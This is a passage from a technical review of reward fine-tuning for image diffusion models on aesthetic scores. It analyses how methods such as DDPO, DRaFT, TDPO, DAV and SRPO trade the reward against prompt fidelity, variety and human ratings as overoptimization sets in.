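Prabhudesai's group collected 500 responses per task, and the percentages are consistent with 500 responses to each question in each comparison. With that many responses, the sampling error is about four percentage points at most, so AlignProp's advantage is clear in all six results. The true uncertainty is larger if a few raters gave many of the answers or if the comparisons covered only a few prompts.

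DDPO raised the HPSv2 score on the training prompts from 2.74 to 2.87, but it did no better against AlignProp than Stable Diffusion did without reward training. DDPO won 17.6% of the quality votes against AlignProp and Stable Diffusion won 20.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The raters never compared DDPO with Stable Diffusion directly, but there is no evidence here that they would have noticed the gain in score.

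The two questions were about how good the images looked and how well they matched the text, not how varied they were, so a generator that made the same excellent picture for every seed could win both.

### Newer generators

According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the AlignProp trainer supports only Stable Diffusion pipelines. Many newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards an image instead of the noise itself. They still build the image in steps, so reward backpropagation has the same problem. In June 2026, *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* again named memory use and gradients that grow from step to step as the two main obstacles.

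Researchers have repeated the aesthetic experiment on these models. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) fine-tunes a flow-matching model on the aesthetic score with a new method, VGG-Flow, and compares it with ReFL and DRaFT. It also measures variety and distance from the base model, which the 2023 papers did not do for their aesthetic runs. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) modifies VGG-Flow and a similar method for diffusion models, taking the reward's gradient at the finished image instead of at a one-step estimate. Clark's group had also scored only finished images. With the aesthetic score as the reward, this change raised the reward faster and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Reward Score Matching* also reports "no obvious reward hacking", but its checks for this come from runs on other rewards.

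*LeapAlign* (2026) shortens the route back to two large steps and changes the objective as well. Its loss for an image is

max(0, λ − r(x₀))

where λ is a threshold. An image that scores below λ pushes the weights towards a higher score, and an image above λ has no effect. This amounts to capping the reward, so the earlier proof of collapse doesn't apply if many different images can reach the cap. The cap permits variety without rewarding it, though, so a generator could still settle on a few pictures on the way to λ. Someone also has to choose λ, and for the aesthetic score that means knowing how high it can go before people stop liking the pictures more.

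### What a list of animals can test

In the 2023 papers, the runs that trained only on the aesthetic score used animal names as prompts. These runs show that following the predictor's gradient can raise the score very quickly, and that DRaFT ends up producing near-identical pictures. They don't show how soon a generator starts to drop the details of a longer prompt.

It's also unclear whether longer prompts would delay the collapse. Under other rewards, a larger and more varied set of prompts doesn't prevent the loss of variety. Clark and colleagues trained on the large HPSv2 and PickScore prompt sets and describe the resulting models as overfitted, with less diverse and less photorealistic images. But both of those rewards take the prompt as input. The aesthetic score doesn't, so training on it might lose more of what a detailed prompt describes, or the loss might only be easier to see.

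AlignProp kept 96% of its gain in aesthetic score when tested on animals outside its training set, while DDPO kept 81%. Prabhudesai and colleagues interpret this as good generalization. It may be, but a generator that had collapsed to the same picture for every prompt would also keep its entire score on new animals. Comparing the pictures for different animals, and for different seeds of the same animal, would distinguish generalization from collapse.

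## Second metrics: prompt fidelity and variety as the score rises

Since 2024, several groups have trained generators on the aesthetic score while tracking second metrics, which are measures not used in training. In the most detailed of these runs, both variety and ImageReward had fallen below the base model's level by the time the aesthetic score reached 6.4. The groups disagree sharply about which training methods lower the second metrics most.

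### What the metrics measure

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP's image network turns the image into an embedding, its text network turns the prompt into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Some programs multiply the cosine by a constant, so it's only safe to compare scores from the same program.

ImageReward, the model of human preference, takes the prompt and the image together and returns one number, f, which can be negative. Its developers trained it on people's rankings of generated images, by making

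σ( f(preferred image) − f(other image) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

as large as possible. The value of σ is the predicted chance that a person picks the preferred image, so a gap of 1 between two pictures corresponds to roughly 73%.

To calculate LPIPS for two images, a program runs both through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted squared differences between the network's internal features for each. Identical images get 0. To measure variety, researchers average LPIPS over many pairs of images, and the result depends on which pairs they use. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports one average over images for the same prompt, called LPIPS-P, and another over all images regardless of prompt, called LPIPS-A.

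The simplest check of prompt fidelity is a yes-or-no question. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each picture includes the subject of the prompt. The metric is the number of pictures for which LLaVA answers "no".

### DDPO, measured every 100 epochs

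Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on 40 animal prompts. They ran DDPO for 500 epochs and sampled 32 images per prompt for each evaluation.

| DDPO training | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 300 epochs | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
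| 500 epochs | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The batch size was 64, so if an epoch is one batch, the whole run used 32,000 reward queries.

Over the first 100 epochs, the aesthetic score rises by 0.68, ImageReward rises slightly and variety hardly changes. After that, ImageReward falls by more for each gain in aesthetic score. For every 0.1 gained, it drops by about 0.03 between epochs 100 and 200, and by about 0.28 between epochs 300 and 400. By epoch 500 it is 1.4 below its peak. At that gap, ImageReward's predicted chance that a person would prefer a typical picture from epoch 100 to one from epoch 500 is about 80%.

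In the last 100 epochs, the aesthetic score stays flat while ImageReward falls by 0.72, so the pictures can keep changing after the reward curve flattens. DDPO's normalization may cause this drop, since it keeps the updates large even when the scores for a prompt have converged.

Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Lee and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and at epoch 400 ImageReward had a mean of about 0.27 and a standard deviation of 1.01. With only three runs, that spread means at least one scored below −0.3. One run had therefore probably broken down by epoch 400, even though Lee's group chose it as DDPO's last checkpoint before overoptimization. The safe stopping point may depend on the seed.

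LPIPS-A is a weak measure of variety between seeds because, with 32 images for each of 40 prompts, only 2.4% of all possible pairs show the same animal. If the generator produced one fixed picture per animal, and the pictures for different animals stayed as different as before, LPIPS-A would fall by less than 0.02. The actual fall, from 0.65 to 0.44, must come mostly from pictures of different animals becoming more alike. Shared backgrounds could cause much of it, and Lee's group describe repetitive backgrounds in the output of both DDPO and DRaFT. LPIPS-P measures variety between seeds, but Lee's group published it only as curves, which fall much further for the older methods than for their own.

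### When the animal disappears

Images that share a background can still match the prompt "dog", but Uehara and Zhao, who had also led the work on SEIKO, saw fine-tuning produce images with no dog at all. They were studying training without access to the real reward. They scored about 255,000 AVA photographs with the LAION predictor and trained a small network, r̂, to imitate those scores. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on r̂ by reward backpropagation.

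Uehara and colleagues say that the LAION predictor gives high scores even to nearly identical images that don't match their prompts. They therefore gave each image an adjusted score: the LAION score if LLaVA detects the animal named in the prompt, and zero if it doesn't. For the baseline without their remedy, they report results for 400 images at each of four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Adjusted score | Pictures without the animal | Average score of the other pictures |
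|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.79 | 0 | 5.79 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 | 6.23 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 | about 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 389 | about 7.3 |

The last column follows from the other two. It shows that someone looking only at the aesthetic scores of the remaining pictures would see little difference between checkpoints 3 and 4, although the animal had vanished from 97% of the output.

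This agrees with the prediction from the tilted-distribution argument that the subject would last a long time and then vanish quickly. The test was imperfect because the generator was maximizing the score from an imitation of the LAION predictor, and the imitation had been trained only on photographs. Errors in the imitation may have caused the failure sooner than the LAION predictor itself would have.

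The baseline even had a KL penalty with a weight of 1. According to the formula for the optimum, that weight makes a picture that scores one point higher only 2.7 times as common relative to the rest, which is too small an effect to raise the number of pictures missing their animal from 0 to 389 out of 400. Perhaps r̂ gave the failed pictures far higher scores than the real predictor would, or the program applied the penalty more weakly than the formula implies. Either way, the stated weight is a poor guide to how much protection the penalty gave.

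The proposed remedy, BRAID, subtracts an uncertainty estimate, ĝ, from the imitation's score, r̂, and training maximizes the difference with the KL penalty also applied. SEIKO adds an uncertainty term instead, but BRAID penalizes unfamiliar pictures because it can't check them against the real predictor. One version of BRAID trains several imitations on resampled data and uses the lowest of their scores.

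BRAID reached a higher adjusted score than the baseline when each method was taken at its best checkpoint by the LLaVA check. Uehara's group plot the comparison without giving exact values. The baseline was also fine at checkpoint 2, where it averaged 6.87 with no animal missing. Asking the yes-or-no question during training and stopping at the first few "no" answers would have been enough to prevent the worst failure.

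### TDPO and the neuron resets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, attribute overoptimization partly to how DDPO distributes credit. DDPO gives all 50 denoising steps the same signal, computed from the finished picture. Their method, TDPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partly denoised picture xₜ. The signal for a step is then

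T(xₜ) = R(x₀) − R_φ(xₜ)

where R(x₀) is the score the picture actually got and R_φ(xₜ) is the critic's prediction. If the critic expected 6.5 and the picture ended at 6.8, the signal is +0.3. Reinforcement learning has long used critics in this way. TDPO also updates the generator separately for each denoising step, which makes 100 updates per round of 256 images, compared with two in the PyTorch version of DDPO.

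The other part of their explanation is primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit to what it saw early in training. They looked for it in the critic's neurons, and called a neuron dormant if its output was always zero. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons hold a network back and that resetting them helps. Zhang's group found the opposite:

- Resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimization worse.
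- Resetting all the neurons also made it worse, though by less.
- Resetting only the active neurons, every 10 epochs, reduced it. The version of TDPO that does this is called TDPO-R.

They conclude that dormant neurons limit overoptimization and that the bias lies in the active ones. The first two results rule out one simpler explanation, that any reset helps because it weakens the critic. But the conclusion is still a conjecture, because nobody showed what the dormant neurons do and the published settings list only one random seed.

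Zhang's group trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 45 animal names and plotted scores from ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore against the aesthetic score. At the same aesthetic score, DDPO and AlignProp scored lower on the other three models than TDPO and TDPO-R did. Giving DDPO 100 updates per round made it learn faster but also overoptimize more. TDPO-R's resets worked better than a KL penalty. The plots have no table, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

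Among pictures that all scored about 7, AlignProp's shared one painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO and TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs. The DDPO result suggests that training on the aesthetic score doesn't always turn photographs into artwork. Since the predictor was the same and the scores were similar in every case, a generator's final style depends partly on the training method.

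### Later tests of TDPO

Two other groups have since run TDPO on the aesthetic score, and neither confirmed that it protects variety. Lee and colleagues trained with it for 100 epochs and got an aesthetic score of 6.78 with an LPIPS-A of 0.39, the lowest of any method they tested. Its ImageReward was higher than DDPO's (0.51 versus 0.27), but the runs varied too much to conclude that TDPO does better on that metric.

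*Do Less, Achieve More* compares methods at an aesthetic score of 7, again on animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. TDPO reached that score in 9.5 hours and DDPO in 12.3, but TDPO did much worse on the other metrics, with an ImageReward of −0.47 against DDPO's 0.97 and an LPIPS of 0.41 against 0.58.

These results conflict with Zhang's, but they may not be a fair test of TDPO. Lee's group used batches of 64, while Zhang's group used 256 images per round, and TDPO may need the larger number because it makes so many updates. Both later comparisons also list the method as TDPO, the name of the version without resets, so they may not apply to TDPO-R. The researchers in both were comparing TDPO with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Still, the low LPIPS figures are better evidence about variety, because Zhang's group judged it by eye and published no measurement.

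### Searching first and training afterwards

Lee's group propose DAV, a method that alternates between searching for high-scoring pictures and training the generator to imitate them. At each denoising step of the search, DAV draws four candidates, using the predictor's gradient to steer them. It estimates the score each would lead to and picks one at random, giving those with higher estimates a greater chance. It then trains the generator to make the chosen sequences of steps more probable.

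Their argument that this preserves variety depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Let η be the distribution of pictures the search finds and p the generator's distribution. Imitation minimizes KL(η ‖ p), while they describe policy-gradient methods as minimizing a divergence like KL(p ‖ η), with the generator's distribution first. Suppose the search finds two equally common kinds of wolf and the generator produces only one of them. KL(p ‖ η) is then log 2, about 0.7 nats, but KL(η ‖ p) is infinite because the generator gives zero probability to half of what the search found.

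That argument covers only one round, though. Each new search starts from the current generator, not from the base model. If the search and the imitation were both exact, and if every step counted equally, a round would multiply the probability of each picture by exp(r/α), where α sets the strength of the search. After k rounds,

pₖ(x | c) ∝ p₀(x | c) · exp( k · r(x) / α )

This is the tilted distribution with β = α/k, which collapses onto the highest-scoring picture as k grows. DAV may have a better way of reaching it, but it still has to stop at some point or include a penalty for moving away from the base model, as the DAV-KL variant does.

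After 100 epochs, DAV had an aesthetic score of 8.04, compared with 7.22 for DRaFT and 6.83 for DDPO. Its ImageReward was 0.95, about the same as the base model's, but its variety, measured by LPIPS-A, fell from 0.65 to 0.53. DDPO had lost nearly as much variety by the time its aesthetic score reached 6.70. DAV-KL, which adds a KL penalty, kept LPIPS-A at 0.58 and raised ImageReward to 1.13, but its aesthetic score was 6.99, about one point lower than DAV's.

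DAV may succeed partly because the score has little influence on the early denoising steps. The estimated reward loses 10% of its weight with each step further from the finished picture, so the first step gets about 0.6% of the last step's weight. When Lee's group lowered this discount to 5% per step, which raises the first step's share to about 8%, the generator overoptimized. This fits the reasoning behind Annealed Importance Guidance, which leaves the early steps to the base model.

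DAV isn't a like-for-like replacement for DDPO, because it used the predictor's gradient in this experiment and DDPO uses only scores. DAV also takes 82 GPU-hours, compared with 1.7 for DRaFT.

The same study includes DAS, which searches during generation without changing the generator's weights. DAS reached 7.22, the same score as DRaFT, with an LPIPS-A of 0.65 and an ImageReward of 1.07. Fine-tuning with DRaFT had lowered these to 0.46 and 0.19. Images can therefore average 7.2 and still vary as much as the base model's, at least between animals, and DRaFT's losses at that score come from the way it raised the score. The disadvantage of DAS is that it must repeat the search for every picture.

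### What KL penalties saved

Lee and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the two older methods, DRaFT and DDPO. For DRaFT, the penalty kept LPIPS-A at 0.59, compared with 0.46 without it, but lowered the aesthetic score from 7.22 to 6.78. ImageReward stayed low, at 0.23, and training took 220 GPU-hours. For DDPO, LPIPS-A was about the same with the penalty (0.47) as without it (0.48). ImageReward was higher with the penalty (0.47 compared with 0.28), but the difference is small given how much DDPO's runs varied.

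*Do Less, Achieve More* tested DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a built-in KL penalty. At an aesthetic score of 7, DPOK's images were more varied than DDPO's (LPIPS 0.62 against 0.58) and had a slightly higher CLIPScore, but a lower ImageReward (0.79 against 0.97). DPOK also took 20% more time.

The penalty preserved some variety in two of these three comparisons, but it didn't clearly preserve both variety and ImageReward in any of them. Each test used one penalty strength, so a better setting may exist.

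### Training only some of the steps

In 2026, researchers still treat reaching a set aesthetic score as the goal of training. *Do Less, Achieve More* measures efficiency by the hours a method needs to reach an average score of 7. It proposes AdaScope, an addition to existing policy-gradient methods that trains only some of the 50 denoising steps.

AdaScope chooses which steps to train on for each prompt. After every step, it estimates the finished picture and calculates that estimate's CLIPScore and reward. Training begins once the step-to-step change in CLIPScore has settled down, because by then the picture has a recognizable structure. It ends once the change in reward has settled down too. On average, training runs from about step 5 to step 32.

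| Method, at an aesthetic score of 7 | Hours | ImageReward | CLIPScore | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.291 | 0.58 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 5.2 | 1.03 | 0.295 | 0.67 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.79 | 0.296 | 0.62 |
| DPOK with AdaScope | 7.0 | 0.81 | 0.296 | 0.67 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 0.89 | 0.292 | 0.62 |
| D3PO with AdaScope | 13.5 | 0.76 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| TDPO | 9.5 | −0.47 | 0.289 | 0.41 |
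| TDPO with AdaScope | 4.4 | 0.07 | 0.290 | 0.60 |

Every method stops at the same score, so AdaScope does not lower the reward here. It saves time and raises LPIPS in all four cases. ImageReward improves greatly for TDPO, hardly changes for DDPO and DPOK, and gets worse for D3PO, which learns from comparisons between pairs of images.

Leaving the early steps out of training probably explains some of the gain in variety, but training still changes those steps because all the steps share the same weights. The CLIPScore column isn't fully independent evidence, because AdaScope uses CLIPScore to decide where training begins.

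### The results together

The table below gives the start and end values. Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the prompts, training code and LPIPS averaging may differ between studies.

| Study and method | Aesthetic score | Prompt fidelity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: DDPO | 5.40 → 6.83 | ImageReward 0.90 → 0.27 | LPIPS-A 0.65 → 0.48 |
| Lee: TDPO | 5.40 → 6.78 | ImageReward 0.90 → 0.51 | LPIPS-A 0.65 → 0.39 |
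| Lee: DRaFT | 5.40 → 7.22 | ImageReward 0.90 → 0.19 | LPIPS-A 0.65 → 0.46 |
| Lee: DAV | 5.40 → 8.04 | ImageReward 0.90 → 0.95 | LPIPS-A 0.65 → 0.53 |
| Lee: DAV-KL | 5.40 → 6.99 | ImageReward 0.90 → 1.13 | LPIPS-A 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Uehara: baseline, checkpoint 2 | 5.79 → 6.87 | animal missing 0% → 0% | not measured |
| Uehara: baseline, checkpoint 4 | 5.79 → about 7.3, counting only pictures with the animal | animal missing 0% → 97% | not measured |
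| Zhang: TDPO and TDPO-R | → about 7 | better than DDPO, no figures | judged by eye |
| *Do Less*: DDPO | → 7 | ImageReward 0.97 at the end | LPIPS 0.58 at the end |
| *Do Less*: DDPO with AdaScope | → 7 | ImageReward 1.03 at the end | LPIPS 0.67 at the end |

Near an aesthetic score of 7, DDPO's ImageReward is 0.27 in one study and 0.97 in the other, although both used the same base model and the same kind of prompts. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods within either study. One of Lee's three DDPO runs had probably broken down, so differences between random seeds could explain much of the gap.

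### How independent the metrics are

CLIPScore can share its image network with the aesthetic predictor. If both use the same variant of CLIP, both are linear functions of the same embedding e:

aesthetic score = w · e + b, CLIPScore = t · e

Any defect that doesn't show up in e is then invisible to both. The two can also rise together for the wrong reason. Let u be the direction of w, scaled to length 1. If training turns e slightly towards u, CLIPScore goes up whenever

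t · u > (e · u)(e · t)

which is more likely when the prompt's own embedding points towards w. The prompt "a beautiful oil painting of a wolf" may be such a case, so a more painterly picture could get a higher CLIPScore with no improvement in the wolf. For a bare "wolf" this is less of a danger.

CLIPScore has a different problem with one-word prompts, where it barely changes. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, TDPO and DDPO differ by 1.44 in ImageReward but by 0.002 in CLIPScore. TDPO's pictures may be worse but still show all the animals, or CLIPScore may be missing a real loss of fidelity. The yes-or-no question would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

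ImageReward uses a different vision-language model, BLIP, so it is less likely to share the predictor's blind spots. But its score also depends on how a picture looks, and on animal prompts this probably explains much of the change in the score. In Uehara's test, all 400 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 already contained the right animal. That left almost no room for the subject to match better, so DAV-KL's increase in ImageReward from 0.90 to 1.13 must come mainly from the pictures' appearance. Some of the drops in ImageReward under DDPO and DRaFT may also come from changes in appearance.

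The LLaVA question is easy to interpret, but it detects only a missing subject, so a generator that draws the same dog every time passes. Uehara and colleagues checked LLaVA against human evaluators and report an F1 score of 1.0, the highest possible. But they used pictures from Stable Diffusion, and if nearly all of these contained the requested animal, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored almost as well. The pictures they publish from checkpoints 3 and 4 are better evidence that LLaVA's "no" answers were right. LLaVA also takes in images through a CLIP network, so its answers aren't completely independent of the predictor.

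The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of metric. Lee's group compare DAV with DDPO at epoch 400. At epoch 300, DDPO's aesthetic score was only 0.14 lower, but its ImageReward was 0.67 instead of 0.28, and its LPIPS-A was 0.54 instead of 0.48, slightly above DAV's 0.53. Against that checkpoint, DAV would still have had a much higher aesthetic score and a higher ImageReward, but no advantage in variety. Comparing methods at a fixed score, as Zhang's group and *Do Less, Achieve More* do, removes this choice. But at a score of 7, DDPO may be close to breaking down while a method like DAV can still gain a point.

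## Human judgment: how well and how long the score tracks it

CLIPScore, ImageReward and LPIPS are models too, so it takes human raters to show whether people like the pictures less when one of these scores falls. Prabhudesai's and Jena's groups ran rater studies, but they trained their generators on rewards other than aesthetic scores and compared finished models rather than stages of one run. The evidence on aesthetic predictors comes from people's judgments of ordinary images and from a 2025 study of a newer generator.

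### Choosing between two images

The simplest way to check a predictor is to ask people which of two images they prefer and count how often the predictor scores that image higher. Guessing gets 50%, and even a perfect predictor would get less than 100% because people disagree with each other. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 65.7% for the ImageReward test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.

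These rates put a limit on accuracy. Suppose that a share q of people prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two people picked at random then make the same choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and a predictor that always picks the more popular image matches one random person with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 65.7% means q = 78%, and 59.7% means q = 72%. If people are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is only 65.7% or 59.7%. A predictor that matches individual choices 65% of the time could therefore be nearly perfect or well short of it. Tests that compare a predictor with the majority's choice have a higher limit, so their percentages aren't comparable with these.

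How well an aesthetic predictor does depends heavily on the pairs. For contest photographs, we can estimate the accuracy from the correlation of 0.69 that Hentschel and colleagues found between a linear formula on CLIP embeddings and the average ratings. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the formula picks the higher-rated of two random photographs with probability

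1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 74% for ρ = 0.69. But the LAION predictor picked the clean image in only 42% of the 202 pairs that Hong's group tested. A predictor that guessed would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so it probably has a slight preference for the defective images in this set.

The two results are compatible. Random contest photographs differ in subject, light and composition, which CLIP represents well, while Hong's pairs differ in things like an extra leg. Training on the score produces many pictures of the same subject, so the differences that matter there may be closer to those in Hong's pairs.

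### Why ordinary pairs are a weak test

Even high accuracy on ordinary pairs would reveal little about how the predictor performs during training, because training produces images with higher scores than ordinary pairs usually contain. DDPO's wolf images average 6.63, and other runs reach averages of 7 or 8. In LAION-5B, only one English-captioned image in 3,800 scores 6.5 or more, so about one random pair in 1,900 would include such an image. A predictor that got all of those pairs wrong would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

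Selecting images by score also differs from training a generator to raise it. The predictor learned to match average ratings, so among images like its training data, those that score 7 should have an average rating of about 7. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 such images should therefore raise the average rating by roughly as much as it raises the score. Clark and colleagues used this kind of selection as a baseline for HPSv2, generating 16 images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward.

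Fine-tuning isn't limited to images like the training data, so a predictor could be well calibrated for selection and still be a bad reward.

### People's ratings of six FLUX models

Shen and colleagues directly compared an aesthetic predictor with human raters. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, in five ways, always with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and scored the results with the SigLIP-based Aesthetic Predictor V2.5. Because the aesthetic predictor was not used in training, the comparison tests it as a measure of fine-tuned models, not as a reward.

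Three of the methods, ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO (a policy-gradient method), came from earlier work. Shen's group wrote their own code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV. They also introduced Direct-Align, which adds noise to a finished image and then recovers the image. Because the added noise is known exactly, the program can subtract most of it directly and leave only a small part for the network to predict. This allows training on the early, noisy stages without sending gradients through a long chain of denoising steps.

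Their final method, SRPO, combines Direct-Align with a different use of the reward. HPSv2.1 scores each image twice, once with desired words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with undesired ones. The reward is the difference:

r = f(image) · (C₁ − C₂)

where f(image) is the image embedding, and C₁ and C₂ are the embeddings of the two texts. If HPSv2.1 favours reddish pictures whatever the text, as Shen's group report, that bias raises both scores and largely cancels out.

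Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated images from 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. They graded the images as excellent, good, pass or fail on four criteria: match with the text, realism, detail and aesthetics. The table shows the percentage of "excellent" grades.

| Model | Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | Excellent: aesthetics | Excellent: realism | Excellent: overall |
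|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no fine-tuning | 5.867 | 0.289 | 9.8% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 5.903 | 0.298 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 5.729 | 0.296 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 6.022 | 0.297 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 6.032 | 0.294 | 8.7% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 6.194 | 0.289 | 40.5% | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The predictor and the raters both rank SRPO first for aesthetics, but they agree on the order of only four of the ten pairs formed by the other five models. The correlation between the score and the share of excellent grades for aesthetics is about 0.7 across all six models, but about −0.4 when SRPO is left out.

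The size of a score gain also did not predict how much human grades improved. Direct-Align scores 0.165 higher than the original FLUX, but its share of excellent grades for aesthetics is 1.1 percentage points lower. SRPO scores 0.162 higher than Direct-Align, and its share of excellent grades is 31.8 percentage points higher.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. If annotators graded one image per model for each prompt, there were 2,500 grades per model. The standard error of a 9% share then ranges from about 0.6 points if all the grades are independent to 1.3 points if the five annotators for each prompt always agree. The gaps between FLUX, DRaFT-LV, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align are too small to rank them, but SRPO's lead is far too large to be chance. ReFL probably did worse than FLUX on aesthetics, though the predictor scored it slightly higher.

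SRPO's lead is also due in large part to its training, which its developers designed to increase realism and texture detail, both of which the raters graded. The share of excellent grades also doesn't reflect changes lower on the scale, so this table would not show the improvement if a model turned many failures into passes.

The reward, HPSv2.1, did worse than the aesthetic predictor at identifying the best model. All four methods that raised HPSv2.1 got fewer excellent grades overall than the original FLUX. SRPO had the same HPSv2.1 score as FLUX but got more than five times as many excellent grades. Shen's group also measured ImageReward, which was nearly the same for SRPO and FLUX (1.118 and 1.115). This matters for the studies that use ImageReward to detect overoptimization, because its scores here did not reflect a difference that was obvious to people.

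In a supplement, Shen's group trained FLUX directly on Aesthetic Predictor V2.5. This predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so adding words to the prompt can't affect how it scores an image. Instead, they compared each image with a slightly noisy copy and used the difference in score to form the reward, which cancels any bias that affects both equally. They report that this still reduced reward hacking, but their evidence is a set of pictures for each method, without ratings.

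### Asking raters about artifacts

Shen and colleagues also asked people to judge overoptimization directly. They used Direct-Align to train three models on PickScore, one using only the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one using only the least noisy quarter, and one using all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators saw one image from each model, looked for signs of hacking, such as too much saturation, too much smoothness or too little detail, and marked the worst image as hacked.

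Training on only the last quarter of the process led to a much higher hacking rate. Training on the whole process also led to a considerable rate, which Shen's group attribute to the inclusion of the last quarter. They think training on that quarter makes the generator overfit to PickScore's bias toward smooth images.

This finding complicates the case for leaving the early steps alone. Annealed Importance Guidance, for example, can preserve variety between seeds but does not prevent over-smooth surfaces. The steps to restrain depend on whether the problem is repeated compositions or bad surfaces.

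The hacking rates are relative because annotators could mark only one image in each group of three. If all three models made over-smooth images, two would still go unmarked. The question also named the faults to look for, so the rates don't measure how much those faults would bother people who weren't looking for them.

Automatic metrics may miss the same faults. According to Shen's group, HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to those with purple tones, and ImageReward to those with overexposed areas. Earlier work found that such models tend to score smooth images with little detail more highly. If training on the aesthetic score also made pictures smoother, their ImageReward scores could stay high while people liked them less.

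### How soon the other measures fall

The aesthetic runs in the table below lack human ratings of successive checkpoints. The researchers instead judged the images themselves or used a second metric. The image counts for the runs by Lee and colleagues are based on the assumption that an epoch is one batch of 64.

| Run | Length of training | Aesthetic score | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
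| Lee and colleagues, DDPO | 6,400 images | 6.08 | ImageReward slightly above the base model's |
| Same run | 12,800 images | 6.44 | ImageReward and variety both below the base model's |
| Same run | 25,600 images | 6.83 | last checkpoint before overoptimization, in the authors' judgment; ImageReward 0.27, down from 0.90 |
| Lee and colleagues, DRaFT | 2,560 images | 7.22 | last checkpoint before overoptimization, in the authors' judgment; ImageReward 0.19 |
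| Lee and colleagues, TDPO | 6,400 images | 6.78 | ImageReward 0.51; largest loss of variety |
| Lee and colleagues, DAV | 6,400 images | 8.04 | ImageReward 0.95; some loss of variety |
| Clark and colleagues, DRaFT | at most 8,000 images | 7 or more | nearly identical pictures, judged by eye |
| Black and colleagues, DDPO | 50,000 images | 7.4 | published pictures come from a checkpoint chosen by eye, before deterioration |
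| Prabhudesai and colleagues, AlignProp | 7 epochs | probably about 7.1 | authors stopped in case prompt fidelity fell |
| Uehara and colleagues, BRAID baseline | third checkpoint | about 7.4, counting only pictures with the animal | animal missing from 50 of 400 pictures |
| *Do Less, Achieve More*, TDPO | 9.5 hours | 7 | ImageReward −0.47 |

Something had clearly gone wrong in most of these runs by an aesthetic score of about 7. In the DDPO run by Lee's group, ImageReward fell below the base model's value well before that. If it fell steadily between the checkpoints at 100 and 200 epochs, it crossed that value after about 10,000 images, at an aesthetic score of about 6.3. Lee's group judged that overoptimization began after 25,600 images, about 2.5 times as many.

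The drop in ImageReward and the overoptimization that researchers see by eye may be different things. ImageReward could drop slightly on pictures that people would find hardly any worse, whereas researchers checking for overoptimization by eye will notice broken or repetitive pictures. People might start to like the pictures less at either point, or at some other point.

### Why "how fast" has several answers

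In the runs by Lee and colleagues, DRaFT overoptimized after fewer images than DDPO, but at a higher aesthetic score. Its last acceptable checkpoint came after one-tenth as many images as DDPO's and scored 0.39 higher.

Counting updates to the weights can reverse the comparison again. The DDPO run by Black and colleagues used about six times as many images as the DRaFT run by Clark and colleagues, but made about 780 updates, compared with 2,000 for DRaFT. The size of an update also varies with the learning rate and with how consistently the gradients point the same way. When training FLUX, Shen and colleagues saw noticeable changes within 30 steps with methods that follow the reward's gradient, while policy-gradient training needed more than 100 steps for similar results.

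Counting images also leaves out some calls to the predictor. DAV scores four estimated pictures at each of the 50 denoising steps, so 6,400 finished images involve about 1.3 million reward evaluations. If the reward came from a paid human rater, DAV would be by far the most expensive method in the table. With the LAION predictor, the extra calls only add computing time.

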